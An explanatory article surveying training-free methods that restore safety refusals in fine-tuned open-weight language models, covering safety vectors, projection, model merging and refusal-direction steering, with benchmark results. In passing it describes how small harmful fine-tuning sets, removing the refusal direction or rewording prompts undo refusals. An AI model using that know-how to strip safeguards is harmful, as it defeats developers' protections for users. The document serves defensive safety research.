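# Training-free safety patches for language models: how well restored safety survives adaptive attack, prefilling and further fine-tuning

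## How fine-tuning weakens safety training, and why people repair it without retraining

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers who turn such a model into a chat assistant also train it to refuse requests for help with serious harm, such as fraud or weapon-making. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of a particular job, often weakens those refusals, even when the examples are harmless. A safety patch is a change that restores a model's safe behaviour after it has weakened. Researchers call a patch training-free if it needs no further training of the model it repairs. Nearly all the evidence about training-free patches comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, with about 1 to 14 billion parameters, and very little comes from the strongest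 commercial systems.

### From predicting text to refusing requests

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, converts each token into a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention gathers information for each token from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). Each step adds its output to the numbers it received. If x is a token's list on entering a layer, the layer computes h = x + attention(x and the tokens before it) and passes h + feedforward(h) to the next layer.

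Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text, and they change with every prompt. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that define the attention and feed-forward steps. They are set during training and stay fixed while the model answers. Some patches change the weights by adding a safety vector or merging in a safe model, while others only steer the activations during generation.

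In the first stage, pretraining, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to reduce its error in predicting the next token across a huge collection of text. The resulting model can continue almost any text and has little tendency to refuse. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compared models before and after the later training stages and found almost no refusals in the pretrained models and reliable refusals in their chat versions. The later training also made the chat versions refuse more harmless prompts.

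Safety training relies mostly on supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect requests paired with good answers, including harmful requests paired with refusals, and train the model to produce those answers. Preference training follows, using pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and its scores guide the training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pairs directly, without a second model. For harmful requests, the better answer is a refusal. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) used the model's own ordinary answer as the worse one and prompted the same model to write the refusal.

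*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open family of models, describes this sequence followed by a round of reinforcement learning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reuses the recipe without that last round, training on 2.1 million supervised examples and then 150,000 preference pairs. The safety dataset CoCoNot supplied 10,957 of the examples and 2,203 of the pairs.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, to test the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models from each stage of training. The pretrained model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the prompts. That rate fell to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning, then rose a little after preference training. The last stage reversed only part of that rise, leaving the finished chat model at 3.9%. So even the developers' own later training can make a model slightly less safe.

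### How a safety test produces a number

The simplest way to measure safety is a static test: a fixed set of harmful prompts, each put to the model as written. A judge then labels every answer as harmful or not. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases to search for, or, most often, another language model. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, as scored by the judge. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, write it as

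ASR = (number of prompts in H whose answer the judge labels unsafe) / (number of prompts in H),

where H is the set of harmful prompts. Suppose a tester puts 400 prompts to a model and the judge finds 68 harmful answers. The ASR is 68/400, or 17%. If the 400 prompts are a random sample of the requests that matter, chance alone puts a margin of nearly 4 percentage points on either side of that figure, so a patch that moves it from 17% to 15% has shown very little.

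The choice of judge can matter as much as the choice of prompts. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful whenever the answer contains no refusal phrase, so a muddled or useless reply counts as a success. It therefore adds a second measure, in which a language model grades each answer from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). Model judges make mistakes too. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses the judge that comes with SORRY-Bench, whose agreement with human labels, corrected for chance, is 81% (Cohen's kappa). In one of the paper's examples, this judge marked a request as fulfilled although the answer was essentially harmless.

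Static tests also use prompts that nobody has adapted to the model under test, and a better judge can't fix that. A low ASR on a static test is therefore weak evidence of how the model will fare against an attacker who can try again after each refusal.

### Harmless data, fewer refusals

A finding in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) set off the search for repairs. Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They could train GPT-3.5 Turbo only through OpenAI's paid service. Their static test had 330 harmful prompts, 30 for each of 11 categories in the two companies' usage policies. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate below is the share of answers with the worst grade.

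| Model | Fine-tuning data | Harmfulness rate before | After one pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Fine-tuning on deliberately harmful data did far more damage than fine-tuning on harmless data. Ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. But honest developers have more reason to worry about harmless fine-tuning, because they have no reason to expect it to weaken safety and may never test for it.

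Fine-tuning on tasks such as summarising or brainstorming can undo refusals, partly because of the training objective. It raises the probability of the target answers given their prompts but does nothing to preserve behaviour that the examples do not exercise. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may also forget its earlier training, or that helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict. Fraser and colleagues later had a small Llama model write its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions and fine-tuned it on those. Harmfulness rose much less than it did with the human-written answers, so the damage comes mainly from the model learning something new rather than from any change to its weights.

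Wang and colleagues tested how fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety training. They inserted alarming keywords into harmless instructions, so that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused most of them, and then fine-tuned the model to answer these instructions helpfully. The attack success rate afterwards was 69% when four keywords were scattered through each instruction, but 5% when the same four were in a block at the end, though the model had at first refused both sets about equally often. Ordinary harmless data weakened safety only modestly in their setting. They suggest that the model can learn to ignore a block in a fixed place, but cannot do this with scattered keywords, so it learns to refuse less in general. If so, harmless data is dangerous to the extent that it trains a model out of refusals it would otherwise give.

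Recent work confirms the basic finding and shows that the effect varies widely. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four chat models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on up to five kinds of harmless data and measured the average refusal rate over seven benchmarks. The rate fell in 15 of 16 cases. Training on mathematics problems lowered it by 0 to 5.6 percentage points, and training on Dolly lowered it by 26 to 44. Programming data lowered it by 0.3 points in one model and 64.5 in another. Refusal rates also varied by benchmark, with one medical model refusing 79.5% of the requests in one and 22.1% in another.

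How the developer fine-tunes also matters. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on only 100 Alpaca examples. Updating all the weights raised ASR from 6.2% to 75.4% and lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 69% to 55%. With LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights and leaves the rest unchanged, ASR ended at 2.4%. Results also vary by chance, since Fraser and colleagues repeated one fine-tuning recipe, changing only the random seed, and the resulting models fulfilled anywhere from 73% to 82% of the harmful requests.

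The damage is milder in the fine-tuned models that people publish. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested public fine-tuned versions of two small models. The eight derived from Llama-3.2-1B lost 4.9 points of safety on average, though one of them gained 6.2. The four derived from Qwen3-1.7B lost nothing on average, though one fell by 13.5 points. Developers therefore have to measure the damage, because they can't predict it from a model's description, and many will find something to repair.

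### Why repair without retraining

The obvious remedy is to repeat the safety training after fine-tuning, or to mix refusals into the fine-tuning data. Mixing helps only partly. When Qi and colleagues added 500 safety examples to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after fine-tuning was 19.7% instead of 31.8%, still well above the original 5.5%. Adding 1,000 examples did no better.

Full retraining is difficult because a company that publishes a chat model seldom publishes everything it used to make the model safe. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) add in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* that preference training in a field such as medicine or law needs safety data from that field, which often does not exist. Methods that protect safety during fine-tuning need the fine-tuning data, but someone who downloads a finished model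 from a public site usually has neither that data nor the training recipe.

Patching is also faster than retraining: Seth and colleagues estimate seconds for a patch to the weights and hours for a fine-tuning run with safety constraints. This argument is weaker for a single model, because safety training takes little computation compared with pretraining. In the figures Türkoğlu quotes for OpenAI's InstructGPT, supervised and preference training together took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3. Guo and colleagues also needed only ten safety examples to bring ASR back to zero after their 100-example fine-tuning. A developer with one damaged model and a few hours to spare could reasonably retrain it.

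The case for patches is much stronger when a model has many fine-tuned copies. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them, where popular models have many descendants. Han and Takahashi counted about 2,700 derivatives of four small models. They propose computing one patch per family from the aligned original (the safety-trained model before fine-tuning) and attaching it to any descendant. Companies that fine-tune models for paying customers also have many copies to repair. In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) prepare one patch in advance and apply it to every customer's model in about half a second. They estimate that methods that adjust the strength of the repair for each model take 10 to 100 seconds, and that protection during fine-tuning adds about 1,000 seconds.

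### What "training-free" leaves out

A training-free patch repairs a deployed model without gradient training, which means repeatedly making small corrections to the model's weights to reduce an error. Creating the patch may still involve training. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, repair a model by adding a safety vector, but to get that vector they first fine-tune a copy of the aligned original on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. Li and colleagues train the patch itself on thousands of harmful and harmless examples, against a model that they corrupt step by step for the purpose. Both methods count as training-free here because neither trains the customer's or downloader's model to repair it.

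Training-free methods can also use data. Han and Takahashi compute their patch by running about 6,000 prompts through the aligned original, which takes a minute or two on one graphics processor. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, 2024) needs neither data nor training, since it uses only the weights of a pretrained model and its aligned version. Most patches also have a strength setting that somebody must choose, and all of them need a safe model to start from.

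On static tests such patches can work very well. Bhardwaj and colleagues cut the average rate of harmful answers from 18.6% to 5.1% in models fine-tuned with small add-ons, and from 9.2% to 1.5% in fully fine-tuned ones. In Han and Takahashi's Llama family, fine-tuning lowered safety by 4.9 points and the patch raised it by 8.5, so the patched models scored higher than the aligned original. Han and Takahashi used only fixed prompts, and they make no claim about attackers who adapt to the model or have access to its weights. A patch that only made the model open with an apology when a request sounds dangerous could earn a similar score, so the score alone doesn't show what the patch restored. Such a patch might fail as soon as someone wrote the first words of the answer for the model, searched for a better phrasing, or fine-tuned the model again.

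## Patches that change the weights: safety vectors, projection and merging

A weight patch computes new weights for a damaged model from its own weights and those of related models. The models must share an architecture so that each weight in one has a counterpart in the others. Most weight patches add a safety vector, project the change made by fine-tuning, or merge the damaged model with a safe one.

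Suppose a toy model consists of two numbers, its safety and its skill at some task. The aligned original is A = (1, 0), fully safe and not yet trained for the task. Its unsafe counterpart, U = (0, 0), is a copy that has lost its refusals. Fine-tuning A produces F = (0.3, 0.8). The task vector is the difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning, which here is D = F − A = (−0.7, 0.8). A perfect patch would change F to (1, 0.8). A real model has billions of weights, and nobody can read its safety or skill directly from them.

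### Adding a safety vector

Task arithmetic means adding task vectors to a model to give it a skill, or subtracting them to take one away. A safety vector applies the same idea to refusals. It is the difference between a safe model and an unsafe counterpart, here S = A − U = (1, 0), and the patched model is

P = F + γS,

where γ sets the strength. With γ = 0.7 the toy model becomes (0.3, 0.8) + 0.7 × (1, 0) = (1, 0.8), which is the perfect repair.

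Bhardwaj and colleagues call this method RESTA. For U, they use a copy of the aligned original that has been fine-tuned to be harmful, which should differ from the original in safety and little else. The pretrained model has had no safety training, but it has had no training as an assistant either, so if it were used as U, the difference would mix safety with helpfulness.

Bhardwaj and colleagues justify the patch by assuming that fine-tuning adds an ideal task vector T and subtracts some amount λ of the safety vector S, so that F = A + T − λS. After the patch, the model is A + T − (λ − γ)S, and the damage vanishes when γ = λ. In practice nobody knows λ. They use γ = 0.5 for every model, which would leave the toy example at (0.8, 0.8). The algebra also omits damage in directions other than S.

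RESTA has an optional first step called DARE, short for "drop and rescale". It sets a random fraction p of the task vector's entries to zero and divides the others by 1 − p. With p = 0.3, the toy example's safety loss of −0.7 becomes 0 three times in ten and −1 the other seven times, so the average is still −0.7. Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that zeroing entries lets the safety vector have more effect. The benefit was small. DARE lowered the rate of harmful answers from 13.2% to 12.2% on one test, but raised it slightly on another in fully fine-tuned models.

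RESTA's headline averages cover three existing question sets but leave out CatQA, a set of 550 questions that the same team wrote. On CatQA, RESTA cut the rate of harmful answers from 33.6% to 12.2% in models fine-tuned with small add-ons, and from 22.2% to 4.3% in fully fine-tuned ones. The original aligned model's rate was 2.2%. The recovered share, which is the part of the lost safety that a patch restores on a given test, was therefore 68% in the first case and 89% in the second. CatQA should, if anything, overstate the method's benefit, because the 100 questions used to make the safety vector came from it.

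Task scores fell only slightly, by an average of 2.4% with add-ons and 0.5% with full fine-tuning. All the experiments used Llama-2-7B-Chat and fixed harmful questions. These were all plain requests, even in the set called AdversarialQA.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ENCHTABLE*, try to make the vector cleaner and to choose its strength less crudely. They also create an unsafe counterpart, using 1,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs, but they train a linearised version of the model:

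f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; A) + (θ − A) · ∇f(x; A).

Here f is the model's output for input x, θ is the set of weights being trained, and ∇f is the rate at which the output changes as each weight changes, measured at the original aligned model's weights. In this version the effects of two weight changes add up, so a vector learned this way should interfere less with whatever else a model has learned.

EnchTable then scales the vector twice. The first factor applies to the whole model:

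α = β × (size of the task vector) / (size of the safety vector).

With the default β = 0.1, the scaled safety vector is a tenth as large as the task vector. The strength of the repair therefore depends on how far fine-tuning moved the weights, which may have little to do with how much it damaged safety. A long, harmless fine-tuning run would get a stronger repair than a short, damaging one. In the toy example, α is only 0.11 and the patched model is (0.41, 0.8).

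The second factor differs from layer to layer. Wu and colleagues break each layer's safety vector and task vector into directions ranked by strength (a singular value decomposition) and keep the stronger half of each. They then compute an interference score,

s = ‖(LᵀL − I) Σ (RᵀR − I)‖₁,

and multiply that layer's safety vector by e^(−s). L and R hold the output and input directions of the two vectors side by side, Σ holds their strengths, I is the identity matrix, and the bars mean the sum of absolute values. If the safety and task directions are at right angles, s is zero and the safety vector keeps its full strength. The more they overlap, the weaker it gets. One drawback is that the score ignores sign. A layer in which fine-tuning moved straight against the safety vector also counts as overlapping, so the layers that most need repair may get the least.

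Both parts of the method, linearised training and scaling, mattered. Wu and colleagues tested a Llama-3 model fine-tuned for programming, which gave unsafe answers to 80.2% of harmful questions. The full method cut that to 2.9%. With ordinary instead of linearised training the rate was 63.7%, and without scaling it was 80.6%. The unscaled vector also left the programming score unchanged, which suggests that it was too small to have any effect. The vector also needs to come from a safety-trained model. When the team derived it from a pretrained model instead, 72.7% of the answers were unsafe.

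### Projecting the fine-tuning update

Projection splits a vector into a part that lies along chosen directions and a part at right angles to them. The toy's task vector (−0.7, 0.8) splits into (−0.7, 0) along the safety axis and (0, 0.8) off it. Projecting the safety change out keeps (0, 0.8) and gives A + (0, 0.8) = (1, 0.8), again the perfect repair. Projecting onto the safety axis keeps (−0.7, 0) and gives A + (−0.7, 0) = (0.3, 0), which keeps all the damage and loses the skill.

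Safe LoRA, the best-known method of this family, projects onto. For each layer, Hsu takes V, the aligned model's weights minus the unaligned model's, and forms the matrix

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖,

where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. If ΔW is the change that fine-tuning made to the layer, Safe LoRA compares ΔW with CΔW by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Layers that score below a threshold τ get CΔW in place of ΔW, and the others stay as they are. The unaligned model is usually the public pretrained version.

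The reasoning is that safety suffers when an update strays from the direction of alignment training. But reversing the sign of ΔW leaves its score unchanged, so the score can't distinguish an update that strengthens safety from one that undoes it. In the toy example, an update of (−0.7, 0) would get the maximum score of 1 even though it only reduces safety.

Safe LoRA nevertheless works well in Hsu's experiments, probably because C also shrinks the part of the fine-tuning update that a true projection would keep at full size. C multiplies each direction by a factor, and across a layer's thousands of directions these factors add up to only ‖V‖. The average factor is therefore close to zero unless the pretrained and aligned models differ greatly, so the chosen layers return almost to the aligned original, which is safe.

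Hsu's first test fits this explanation. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its ASR from 3.0% to 95.8% and lowered its score on a conversation benchmark from 6.3 to 4.5 out of 10. Applying Safe LoRA to every layer returned both figures almost exactly to their original values. The fine-tuning had added nothing worth keeping, so erasing it was the ideal result here.

In a second test, the fine-tuning data mixed the harmful examples with 1,000 dialogue summaries, to check whether the patch would preserve a useful skill. Changing only seven weight matrices, about 11% of those that fine-tuning had changed, cut ASR from 45.5% to 8.8%. The summarisation score fell from 50.7% to 49.8%, compared with 34% before fine-tuning. This is good evidence that undoing a few well-chosen changes can remove most of the harm. The patch was less effective on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where it had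 to change about 35% of the matrices and ASR fell only from 20.6% to 10.3%.

The attacker in these experiments controls the fine-tuning data, while the test uses fixed harmful prompts. Hsu's main experiments include no jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), and Hsu concedes that an attacker who knows the method might get past it.

*CSULoRA* (2026) scales updates gradually instead of making an all-or-nothing choice. It keeps the part of an update that agrees fully with alignment training and shrinks the rest, more strongly where the agreement is weaker. Its experiments also use harmful fine-tuning data. The paper warns that the difference between a pretrained and an aligned model is only a proxy for safety and may be noisy, incomplete or mixed with other things the model learned.

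Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested that stand-in on five Llama and Qwen models of up to 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on mathematics problems, on harmful answers, or on a mixture with 20% harmful data. Keeping only the part of an update along the strongest alignment directions, rather than along random ones, made mathematics training more effective, but it also made the models trained on harmful answers more harmful. When they removed that part from the mixed update, harmfulness and mathematical accuracy both fell. Compared with removing random directions, removing alignment directions reduced accuracy more and made the model no safer.

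So models seem to be sensitive to the strongest alignment directions whatever they are learning. This is a serious problem for any method that, like Safe LoRA, treats the difference between aligned and pretrained weights as a safety axis. It matters less for RESTA, whose vector comes from a copy of the model that differs mainly in its harmful training. Ponkshe and colleagues did not test such vectors, and their safety measure was again a fixed set of harmful prompts.

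### Merging with a safe model

The simplest merge averages the fine-tuned model with the aligned original. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, use the formula

M = (1 − λ)A + λF.

Here λ is the weight given to the fine-tuned model. With λ = 0.5 the toy model becomes (0.65, 0.4), which regains half of the lost safety and gives up half of the skill. The formula is the same as A + λD, so merging only shortens the task vector. No value of λ gives (1, 0.8), because that point is not on the line between A and F.

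Real models do better than the toy model because skill need not shrink in proportion to the weights. Farn and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models on four harmless tasks, repeating each run with three random seeds. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's safety fell most after training on medical conversations, which raised its ASR from 0% to 30.1% on one set of harmful prompts and from 1.2% to 38.9% on another. Merging cut these rates to 0.3% and 4.1% and slightly raised the medical score, from 0.571 to 0.574. The merged model also scored better than the fine-tuned one at reasoning and programming.

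Farn and colleagues chose λ by task performance alone, so they can't have tuned the merge to their safety tests. The gains were smaller elsewhere. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on reasoning, merging lowered the ASR on the second set of prompts from 17.9% to 12.3%, a recovered share of 63%. Merging hardly changed the ASR of the same model trained on programming. Farn and colleagues tested only plain harmful requests and left jailbreaks to future work.

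Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, merge only the layers that look damaged. They first train a safe model from the aligned original, using up to 2,500 harmful requests with safe answers. Then they score each layer of the fine-tuned model with Safe LoRA's cosine, and where the score is below τ they replace the layer's update with

αΔW_f + (1 − α)ΔW_s,

where ΔW_f is the fine-tuned model's update and ΔW_s the safe model's. The toy's update scores 0.66. With τ = 0.7 it would qualify for merging, and if the safe model were simply the aligned original, α = 0.7 would give (0.51, 0.56). The benefit of the method comes from the layers it leaves alone, which a toy with one layer can't show.

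SafeMERGE's score also ignores sign, so an update exactly opposed to safety would score as high as one that agrees with it. Djuhera and colleagues nevertheless interpret a low score as meaning that an update is at right angles to safety or opposed to it. The score still selects useful layers. On a Llama-3.1 model trained on mathematics problems, selecting layers by this score gave 78.5% accuracy and 8.8% harmful answers, while selecting them by how much their weights had changed gave 42.1% and 17.4%.

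For Qwen-2-7B-Instruct trained on the same mathematics problems, SafeMERGE cut the share of harmful answers from 25.3% to 8.2%, compared with 18.8% for RESTA and 22.3% for Safe LoRA. The original aligned model's rate was 18.2%, so SafeMERGE did much more than restore its safety. The extra safety must come from the safe model used in the merge, which had additional safety training and gave harmful answers to only about 7% of the same prompts. The comparison therefore partly reflects which methods had such a model. Djuhera and colleagues also chose the safe model by its score on the same harmfulness tests they use to report results. They place jailbreak evaluation outside the scope of their study.

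Their comparison includes Farn and colleagues' merge, which did worse than SafeMERGE in most cases. But they write its formula as the fine-tuned weights plus half the aligned original's weights, so the coefficients sum to 1.5 instead of 1. If they ran it that way, the result is weak evidence against plain averaging.

A merge can also combine a domain vector with an alignment vector, starting from a model that has neither:

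M = U + aD + bS.

The merged model's safety depends heavily on which model was fine-tuned to produce the domain vector D. If it was the aligned original, then a = b = 1 gives (0, 0) + (−0.7, 0.8) + (1, 0) = (0.3, 0.8), which is the damaged model again. The alignment vector needs a weight of 1.7 to offset the safety loss in D. If D instead comes from fine-tuning a model that had no safety to lose, it might be (0, 0.8), and the sum with the same weights is then (1, 0.8).

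### The same patches on other models

The papers that introduce these methods mostly report success. Wu and colleagues also ran Safe LoRA and RESTA on models that other people had published, with much less even results. In the table below, the first figure in each cell is the share of harmful questions that got an unsafe answer, averaged over four question sets, and the second is the task score. The EnchTable column is for the version that patches only the attention layers. For comparison, the safety-trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave 3.0% unsafe answers.

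| Fine-tuned model | No patch | Safe LoRA | RESTA | EnchTable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, programming | 80.2% / 67.4% | 4.8% / 53.7% | 2.0% / 61.6% | 2.9% / 63.2% |
| Llama-3, mathematics | 47.1% / 59.7% | 57.6% / 3.0% | 4.2% / 44.3% | 0.9% / 57.8% |
| Llama-3, medicine | 8.3% / 73.7% | 4.8% / 56.9% | 23.3% / 61.7% | 0.3% / 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5, programming | 32.4% / 68.3% | 57.5% / 0.0% | 5.6% / 66.2% | 5.4% / 72.6% |
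| Mistral, programming | 64.8% / 40.6% | 80.1% / 31.7% | 64.5% / 40.6% | 15.0% / 43.6% |
| Llama-3 with LoRA, programming | 27.3% / 60.1% | 2.7% / 58.6% | 27.6% / 60.1% | 5.1% / 59.5% |

Safe LoRA did best in the last row, where a small add-on was trained on top of a safety-trained model, the case it was designed for. It failed on the mathematics model, which lost nearly all its skill and became less safe. Two unrelated merging methods, Model Stock and Model Breadcrumbs, gave almost the same figures on that model, which suggests that all three had mostly erased the fine-tuning. Erasing it helps only if the model was safe beforehand, and Wu and colleagues allow for models fine-tuned directly from a pretrained one, which have no earlier safety to restore.

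Safe LoRA left one Qwen2.5 model printing only stray symbols. The automatic judge still labelled 57.5% of that model's answers unsafe, so its labels mean little once a model has broken down. Djuhera and colleagues applied Safe LoRA to another Qwen2.5 model, which they had trained themselves with LoRA from a safety-trained version. That model kept its mathematical accuracy, but harmful answers fell only from 22.1% to 19.4%. The outcome evidently depends as much on how the fine-tuned model was made as on the patch.

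On Mistral and on the Llama-3 model with LoRA, RESTA changed neither the unsafe rate nor the task score, just as EnchTable's own vector had no effect until Wu and colleagues scaled it. The vector was probably too weak in both cases, and a higher strength might have made it work. RESTA failed more seriously on the medical model, where it nearly tripled the rate of unsafe answers and lowered the medical score by 12 points.

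General-purpose merging methods were just as erratic. TSVM left the Llama-3 mathematics model with 0.1% unsafe answers but raised the medical model's rate to 23.9%. TIES cut the Mistral model's rate to 9.4% but raised the mathematics model's to 85.3%.

EnchTable is the only method in the comparison that improved safety on all six models without a large loss of skill. Its developers ran the comparison and had every reason to tune it well. They tested attacks more thoroughly than the other teams, adding ten published jailbreak methods. None of their models had more than 8 billion parameters.

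All these patches take little compute to apply. Safe LoRA takes about a hundredth of a second to compute C for one layer. SafeMERGE can run on an ordinary processor, although it requires training a safe model first. Wu and colleagues report that EnchTable took 395 seconds, while preference training took 9,210 seconds with LoRA and 18,112 seconds on all the weights. On the programming model, EnchTable also left far fewer unsafe answers than either kind of training. The paper's conference reviewers noted that searching for good settings could add a large overhead.

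### Safety lost along an axis nobody measured

So far, the toy example has put all of a model's safety on one axis, with the safety vector pointing along it. Suppose safety also has a second part, such as refusing requests in another language, that lies on a third axis. The aligned original is now (1, 0, 1), and fine-tuning damages both parts, giving (0.3, 0.8, 0.4). Whoever made the unsafe counterpart trained away only the refusals they had in mind, so it is (0, 0, 1). The safety vector is then (1, 0, 0), which has no component on the third axis.

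| Patch | Two axes | With an unmeasured third axis |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.3, 0.8) | (0.3, 0.8, 0.4) |
| Add 0.7 of the safety vector | (1, 0.8) | (1, 0.8, 0.4) |
| Project the safety change out | (1, 0.8) | (1, 0.8, 0.4) |
| Project onto the safety axis | (0.3, 0) | (0.3, 0, 1) |
| Average with the aligned original | (0.65, 0.4) | (0.65, 0.4, 0.7) |

Adding the vector or projecting out the safety change leaves the third number at 0.4. Averaging raises it to 0.7 because it undoes part of every change, including changes nobody knows about. Projecting onto the safety axis restores the third number completely, but only because it discards everything else fine-tuning did, including the skill.

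On a static test that covers only the first axis, adding the vector and projecting the safety change out would both score perfectly, and averaging would score much lower. Yet an attacker who could exploit the third axis would find the averaged model harder to break. The toy example shows that a patch can score perfectly on the behaviour it was built from and do nothing for other behaviours, though not how often this happens in real models.

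RESTA's multilingual results may be a mild case of this. Bhardwaj and colleagues built their safety vectors from English questions and tested four of their patched models on CatQA in three languages. In the two models fine-tuned with small add-ons, the recovered share was 63% in English and 60% in Vietnamese, but only 44% in Chinese. Once patched, these two still answered 38% of the Chinese questions harmfully, compared with 15% for the aligned original. In the two fully fine-tuned models, the recovered share was 79% in English, 61% in Vietnamese and 67% in Chinese.

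## Patches that steer the activations towards refusal

Steering changes a model's activations as it processes each prompt, usually by adding a vector that makes refusal more likely. Unlike a weight patch, which changes the model once for all prompts, steering can in principle change only the answers to harmful requests. However, the simplest version makes the model refuse far too many harmless requests as well.

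Most steering experiments test jailbreaks on ordinary chat models rather than on models whose safety has been weakened by fine-tuning. They show how many refusals steering can add and with what side effects, but they don't measure a prior loss of safety, so they can't show what share of such a loss steering would recover.

### The refusal direction

To find a refusal direction, researchers run two sets of prompts through a model, one that it refuses and one that it answers. They record the activations at a chosen layer, typically at the last token of each prompt, and subtract one average from the other:

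r = (mean activation over refused prompts) − (mean activation over answered prompts).

During generation, the patch replaces the activation h at selected layers with

h' = h + λr,

where λ sets the strength. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed how much this one vector controls. Adding it made chat models refuse harmless instructions, and removing it largely disabled their refusals of harmful ones.

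The two sets are usually harmful and harmless instructions. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) describes adding r as a shift towards the average activation for harmful prompts, so a steered model treats any request as more like a harmful one. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) took both sets from 720 harmful prompts, separating those the model refused from those it answered. The resulting vector should reflect the decision to refuse more than the topic of the request. This method needs a model that still refuses some harmful prompts, so a badly weakened model might need a vector computed from the aligned original.

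Every layer and token position gives a slightly different vector. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) tests each candidate on held-out prompts and keeps the one that best causes refusals when added and prevents them when removed. A single vector is still a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate direction for each group of prompts that call for a refusal.

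Where the direction is computed may also matter. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) found that a direction computed from the attention output, before the layer adds it to the running total of activations, controlled refusals in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. A direction computed from the running total made the text degenerate. Directions from the running total had worked in the 2024 research, so this result may depend on the choice of layers and steering strengths.

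### The margin that a fixed vector buys

Suppose a model refuses whenever its activation has a projection of at least 2 on the refusal direction. A harmful prompt scores −1, so the model answers it. Steering adds 4, which brings the score to 3, and the model refuses. The patch has a margin of 1, so an attacker who rewords the prompt to lower its projection by more than 1 gets an answer again. If p is the prompt's score without steering and λ is the size of the push, then

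margin = p + λ − 2.

A stronger push raises the score of every prompt by the same amount, including harmless ones. With a push of 4, a harmless prompt that scores −3 ends at 1 and still gets an answer. With a push of 6, the harmful prompt's margin rises to 3, but the harmless prompt's score rises to 3 and the model refuses it. Fixed steering therefore adds a constant margin, and its size is limited by how many harmless requests a developer is willing to let the model refuse.

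Sheng and colleagues measured this trade-off by adding their refusal vector to every prompt. In three chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the average refusal rate on jailbreak prompts rose from between 21% and 48% to at least 99%. But Llama-3.1-8B answered only 4% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, down from 92%. Qwen2.5-7B still answered 72% of such questions, but its score on school mathematics fell from 96% to 1%, so a refusal vector can evidently also damage abilities unrelated to refusing.

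### Steering only when a detector fires

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) introduced CAST, which adds the refusal vector only when a prompt looks harmful. CAST computes a condition vector by contrasting harmful and harmless prompts, then compares it with each new prompt's activation. If the similarity falls on the harmful side of a threshold, CAST steers the whole answer.

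CAST searches the earlier layers for the layer and threshold that best separate harmful from harmless training prompts. According to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), the check runs only while the model processes the prompt, so CAST can't react to an answer that turns harmful later. *PatchBench* (2026) uses CAST as a repair by starting from harmful prompts that the model fails to refuse, which for some models leaves only a few hundred examples. *Guiding Giants* (2025) replaces the on-off switch with a small trained controller that reads the prompt's activations and sets the overall steering strength and each layer's share.

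In the toy case, a condition lets the developer use a push of 6 or more without making the model refuse the harmless prompt. But a harmful prompt that the detector misses now gets no push. This seems to have happened in Sheng and colleagues' tests of CAST. CAST raised Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate to 99% or more against two kinds of jailbreak, but left it at exactly 25% against another.

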